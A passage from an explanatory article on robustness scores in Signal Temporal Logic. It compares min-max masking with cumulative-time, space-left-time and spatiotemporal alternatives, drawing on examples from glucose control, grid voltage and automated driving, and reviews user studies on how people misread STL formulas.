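| Little total harm | Carbon monoxide in a garage must stay at or below 35 parts per million | 60 for one minute: −25 | 50 for eight hours: −15 |
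| Promptness | An ambulance must come within 0.1 km of the patient in 15 minutes | arrives after 4 minutes: 0.1 | arrives after 14 minutes: 0.1 |
| Recovery | A freezer must stay at or below −18 °C | warms to −10 and is cold again in 5 minutes: −8 | warms to −10 and stays there: −8 |
| Progress on every sub-goal | A drone must reach four fields | reaches three and misses one by 50 m: −50 | misses all four by 50 m: −50 |

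### When the worst instant is the right measure

If a tank bursts at any pressure above 20 bar, hours at 5 bar can't make up for one moment at 21, and pressures after the burst don't matter. The engineer therefore needs the smallest margin. Collisions are similar. The motion planner of Halder and colleagues has twelve traffic rules. It grades violations of most of them by severity, but for the collision rule it distinguishes only between satisfied and violated.

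Scoring only the worst instant is enough when a longer or repeated violation would not make the outcome worse. The same tank may still need a second requirement, because repeated loading can weaken metal at pressures well below the bursting point.

Some standards limit both a signal's worst value and the total time it spends above lower thresholds. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the voltage limits that IEEE 1547-2018 sets for equipment that feeds power into the grid, such as solar installations. The voltage must never exceed 2.0 times its normal peak. Within any one minute, it may exceed 1.7 times the normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for 3 milliseconds, and 1.3 times for 16 milliseconds.

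### Is the formula at fault, or the score?

A formula that requires only "eventually above 1.2" doesn't require the signal to stay there, so a brief spike can correctly receive a high score even if the engineer wanted the signal to stay above 1.2. To require the output to stay above 1.2 for 0.2 seconds at some point in the first second, the engineer can write F[0,0.8] G[0,0.2](output > 1.2). The table compares the two formulas on made-up signals sampled every 0.05 seconds, so each 0.2-second window contains five samples. The output is 1.0 outside the samples listed.

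| Output while above 1.2 | "Eventually above 1.2" | "Eventually above 1.2 for 0.2 s" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 at one sample | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 at five samples | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 at fifteen samples | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The rewritten formula rules out the spike. But its score is still the lowest margin in the best window, so the last three signals tie. Rewriting the formula can set a minimum duration, but it can't make longer durations score higher.

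Rewriting the requirement can handle other intentions in the same way. A shorter deadline enforces promptness. The engineer could require the freezer, whenever it is too warm, to start a 30-minute stretch at or below −18 °C within five minutes. The freezer that recovers would then pass, and the one that stays warm would fail.

Progress on sub-goals is harder to add, because the requirement to reach all four fields is already complete. The two drones tie because the score takes the minimum across the fields, and rewriting the "and" would change what the drone has to do. The engineer would have to keep a separate score for each field, as some falsification programs do for the parts of a requirement.

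### Counting time: a case from medicine

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor and an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. Chen and colleagues state its requirements as percentages of the day, citing the American Diabetes Association's standards of care. Blood glucose should be below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the time, above 180 mg/dL for less than 25%, and between the two for at least 70%.

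A plain STL requirement that glucose always stay at or above 70 measures something else, namely the lowest reading. With a reading every five minutes, a day has 288 readings, and the 4% target allows at most 11 of them below 70. In these three made-up days, every reading not listed is 100:

| Readings below 70 | Time below 70 | Score of "always at least 70" | Score of the 4% target |
|---|---|---|---|
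| one at 55 | 5 minutes (0.3%) | −15 | 30 |
| 36 at 65 | 3 hours (12.5%) | −5 | −5 |
| 11 at 40 | 55 minutes (3.8%) | −30 | 30 |

The day with three hours at 65 ranks best when these days are compared by their lowest reading, but it is the only one that fails the clinical target.

The last column uses an operator that Chen and colleagues add to STL. It requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window, continuously or not. If the condition must hold at n or more samples, the score is the nth-largest margin. An upper limit is written as the negation of such a requirement. For example, "less than 4% below 70" negates "at least 12 readings below 70", so its score is the twelfth-lowest reading minus 70.

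One instant therefore still determines the score. The day with 11 readings at 40 gets the same score of 30 as the day with a single reading of 55, although 40 is much lower. An engineer can add stricter time limits at lower thresholds, like the steps in the voltage standard. The operator also doesn't account for how the time is divided, so one 50-minute low counts the same as ten five-minute lows.

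A limit on total time can catch violations that limits on single episodes miss. In one simulated day, glucose rose above 180 three times, for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. This day would have satisfied a rule that no episode may last longer than three hours. But the total was 380 minutes, over the limit of 25% of a day, or 360 minutes. The monitor detected the violation at about 20:55, during the third episode.

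Ordinary STL can express such requirements for a finite number of samples, although Chen and colleagues write that it can't. For example, "at least two of three samples" means "samples 1 and 2, or samples 1 and 3, or samples 2 and 3". The min-max score of that formula is the second-largest margin, which is also the new operator's score. Listing the combinations is impractical for the 70% target, which needs 202 of 288 readings, because the list would have more than 10⁷⁰ entries. So the operator is best understood as a very compact way of writing a min-max formula, and it keeps both the worst-case guarantee and the locality.

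The guarantee depends on choosing the right margin. In a worked example, Chen and colleagues require a condition to hold at four of seven samples, whose margins are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. They give the score as 4, but by their own definition it is 3, the fourth-largest margin. If every margin fell by 3.5, only three samples would still meet the condition, so the requirement would fail even though the drop is smaller than 4.

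### Combining size and duration: a case from driving

In an example from Halder and colleagues, a car behind a broken-down vehicle must avoid collisions, make progress and stay in its lane, in that order of priority, so it may have to leave its lane to make progress. Two paths go equally far out of the lane to pass the vehicle, but only one then returns to the lane. Both paths get the same min-max score for "always in lane" because the score measures only the largest deviation. Time robustness, by contrast, measures how long a violation lasts but not how large it is.

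Halder and colleagues combine the two in what they call space-left-time robustness. For a predicate at a given step, the calculation is:

1. Look ahead from that step for as long as the margin keeps the same sign.
2. At each step in that stretch, add the size of the margin to w × τ/K. Here τ is the number of steps since the start of the stretch, K is the length of the plan in steps, and w is a weight that the engineer chooses.
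3. Take the largest of these sums and give it the sign of the margin.

The usual minima and maxima then combine the results. In their traffic tests, w and K are both 15, so each additional step adds 1. With these values, two made-up paths would score as follows:

| Path | Lane margins while outside, in meters | Min-max score | Space-left-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the lane | −0.5, −1, −1, −0.5 | −1 | −3.5 |
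| Stays out until the plan ends | −0.5, then −1 for nine steps | −1 | −10 |

A step lasts 0.2 seconds, so this choice of w makes 0.2 seconds outside the lane as bad as one more meter of deviation. Increasing w favors paths that return quickly over paths that stay close to the lane.

To choose among conflicting rules, the planner gives each rule a cost of zero if it holds, and otherwise a cost equal to the size of its negative score. It rounds the costs into a few levels and compares paths on the most important rule first, using less important rules only to break ties. Halder and colleagues give these levels for the overtaking example, from the best path to the worst:

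| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes and stays outside | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Makes the most progress and stays outside | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The two best paths would tie if the lane rule used the min-max score. Without the rounding, a path with a penalty of 3.005 on an important rule would beat a path with 3.006, even if its penalty on the next rule were 100 instead of 2.

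Their benchmark covers eleven scores. One test used 21 hand-made paths around the obstacle, at one moment before the car leaves its lane and another after it has left:

| Score | Can it distinguish the paths? |
|---|---|
| Min-max | Not after the car has left the lane, when all 11 paths that turn back tie |
| Smoothed min-max | Poorly after the car has left the lane, when nine paths almost tie |
| Time robustness for shifts in both directions | Poorly at both moments |
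| Generalized mean | Well at both moments |
| Duration-severity | Well at both moments |
| Space-left-time | Well at both moments |

Each of the other five scores behaved like one of these. Duration-severity is a compromise between the minimum and the average. While an "always" requirement holds, its score is the smallest margin, so large margins at other instants can't offset a near miss. Once the requirement fails, the score is the average violation, so longer and more frequent violations make it worse.

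In a second test, a simulated car had to make way for an ambulance at a busy intersection. With the time-based score, the car drove off the road and didn't return. With the other scores that Halder and colleagues plot, it moved aside and then came back, although its in-lane score under min-max stayed negative after it left the lane. Space-left-time took about twice as long as min-max to calculate for the lane rule, but the average time for a complete planning step rose only from 355 to 377 milliseconds.

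The benchmark is good evidence that min-max scores can't distinguish some paths that a planner needs to tell apart. It doesn't show which alternative produces the best driving, a comparison Halder and colleagues leave out because the result depends heavily on the settings and rules.

They object to how the generalized mean handles "and". If one part is violated by 100 and the other holds by 0.1, the mean with an exponent of 1 is about −50, half the size of the violation. Similarly, in a rule to keep a safe distance from every nearby vehicle, averaging over ten vehicles would divide a violation involving one of them by ten. Space-left-time avoids this by combining size and duration within each predicate and keeping the minimum for "and", so the largest violation still masks the others.

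### Tolerance in value and time together

Space-left-time robustness is a single number, so it can't tell an engineer how much error in value and how much delay a plan can survive at once. Two separate scores can't either. Suppose a car must be at or below 70 km/h at second 10. It reaches 60 at that moment while slowing steadily by 2 km/h per second. It can tolerate an error of 10 km/h or a delay of 5 seconds, but not both, because each second of delay uses up 2 km/h. The combinations it can just tolerate are:

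| Delay (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed error (km/h) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

*Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) uses a set of pairs as the score. Each pair gives a size of disturbance in value and a size of time shift that the signal can undergo together and still satisfy the requirement. The set contains only the best pairs, where more tolerance of one kind would mean less of the other. As in asynchronous temporal robustness, different parts of the signal may shift by different amounts.

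The main example is a simulated flight of an F-16 that must avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threat corridor by step 581, and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 feet within a set period. The climb requirement limits how much error in value the flight can tolerate for time shifts of fewer than 30 steps, and the corridor requirement limits it for longer shifts, starting at 30 steps. The ordinary score covers only a shift of zero, so it would identify the climb as the critical requirement but would not show that the corridor becomes critical when the jet runs late.

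The calculation still uses minima and maxima, now applied to sets. "And" keeps only the pairs that both parts can tolerate, so at each time shift one requirement can still mask the others. The method also understates some tolerances. Suppose a robot must visit its charger within a minute and is there only at seconds 20 and 21. The visit could shift about 20 seconds either way and still count, but the calculation gives a time tolerance of zero because it requires a single instant at which the robot would be at the charger under every permitted shift. A longer visit would raise this value, as would an earlier one if the deadline were the limit. The set of pairs therefore covers part of what people mean by duration and promptness, but not total harm or the number of violations.

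### Robustness as a constraint

Another repair is to leave the score unchanged but stop maximizing it. The engineer requires a minimum score, large enough to cover the disturbances the system will face, and puts every other preference into a separate objective. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. One scores 0.50 meters and arrives after 58 seconds, another scores 0.35 and arrives after 31, and a third scores 0.10 and arrives after 24. Maximizing the score selects the slowest plan. If the robot's position error is at most 0.3 meters, the engineer can require a score of at least 0.3 and minimize arrival time, which selects the 31-second plan.

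Using the robustness score only as a constraint, with a separate cost function, removes much of the harm that masking does to planning. The worst instant is then used only to reject plans, and the cost function can rank the rest by whatever matters, such as minutes below a glucose limit, the number of noisy trucks, time until recovery, or the remaining distance to each sub-goal.

The required margin has to be realistic, because an optimizer will usually give up any extra margin that worsens the rest of its objective. The requirement should also apply to the min-max score or a lower bound on it, because Damera and colleagues found that a constraint on a generalized mean can accept a near violation.

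Units are easier to handle when requiring a minimum score than when maximizing the score. Requiring a score of at least 3 for speed ≤ 100 is the same as requiring speed ≤ 97. An engineer can therefore tighten each threshold by an amount that suits its sensor and require a score of at least zero.

If the right margin is unclear, the engineer can solve the problem for several margins and compare the results. The general technique, called the ε-constraint method, optimizes one objective while requiring another to reach a set level. Schön and Lindemann describe it and use it to calculate their pairs, and it works equally well for trading robustness against arrival time.

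The main risk is that no plan meets the constraint. Halder and colleagues tested a related method that optimizes the most important rule first, fixes the result as a constraint, and then optimizes the next rule. On 1,750 traffic scenarios, their implementation found no feasible solution in 51.3% of cases and took an average of 4.9 seconds on the others. Their own planner, which combines all the ranked levels into one number, took 0.38 seconds. Part of the difference comes from the solver, which samples paths at random and must discard every sample that breaks a constraint. Still, a controller that relies on a fixed margin needs a fallback, such as minimizing the shortfall.

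Halder and colleagues warn that the weights between objectives in a cost function depend on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret, so they rank rules instead. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) notes that weighted temporal logics express preferences between parts of a formula, and proposes grading whole trajectories by where they run relative to their surroundings.

### What each repair asks of the writer

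| Repair | What the writer has to supply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the formula | a number for each intention, such as a duration or a share of the day, and the right nesting of operators | intentions that nobody wrote down stay out, and behavior beyond the threshold earns no credit |
| Replace the score | a choice of score and its settings, such as w or an exponent | the formula stays the same, but the meaning of the number changes, and settings that suit one task may not suit another |
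| Constrain the score and add a cost | a required margin and a cost for each preference | no plan may meet the margin, or the costs may be out of proportion |

Rewriting the formula is the cleanest fix when an intention has a natural threshold, as the glucose targets do. But it relies on people noticing what a formula permits, and user studies suggest that they often don't. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 people a simulated game of capture the flag on a grid. For each STL formula, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing.

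Participants' most common error was approving formulas that permitted losing plans. They misjudged such formulas more often than not, and they tended to approve formulas whether or not they were valid. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop there. An engineer who reads "eventually above 1.2" and pictures a signal that stays well above 1.2 makes the same mistake, because a brief, slight crossing also satisfies the formula.

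People who knew formal methods scored higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred an English version of the formulas, but neither it nor a decision tree significantly improved their accuracy.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice with examples helps people judge formulas. Some of the 55 participants had to draw three winning paths before approving a formula, or one losing path before rejecting it, and for one group software checked that the paths satisfied the formula. Average accuracy was 67% with this feedback, 66% without it, and 62% for people who drew no paths. Guessing would give 50%. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

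Both studies used artificial games, and many participants had no training in logic. Halder and colleagues reply that in engineering practice, experts write the formulas or programs derive them from data. That answers part of the concern, but the trained participants' overconfidence applies to experts too. Neither study asked people to interpret robustness scores, choose margins or write costs, so the studies provide no evidence that the other two repairs are easier to get right.

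An intention can be lost before any score is computed, when an ambiguous instruction is translated into a formula. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The robot may have to avoid A in every case, or only on its way to C. A path through A to B satisfies the narrower reading and can score well, even if the user wanted the robot to stay out of A altogether. No change to the score would reveal this mismatch. Fushimi and colleagues propose a translator that returns every plausible formula, so that the user can compare example paths and choose.

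Tools can also help writers check their own formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about a related logic, points out that software will apply a property even if its writer misunderstands it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates critical traffic scenarios from the ISO 34502 standard into STL with the help of STL Debugger, a program that calculates what a formula means and generates example signals. The paper reports that the program was useful even for people with a background in logic, including the researchers themselves. For "eventually above 1.2", one generated example with a brief spike could be enough to show the writer that the duration is missing.
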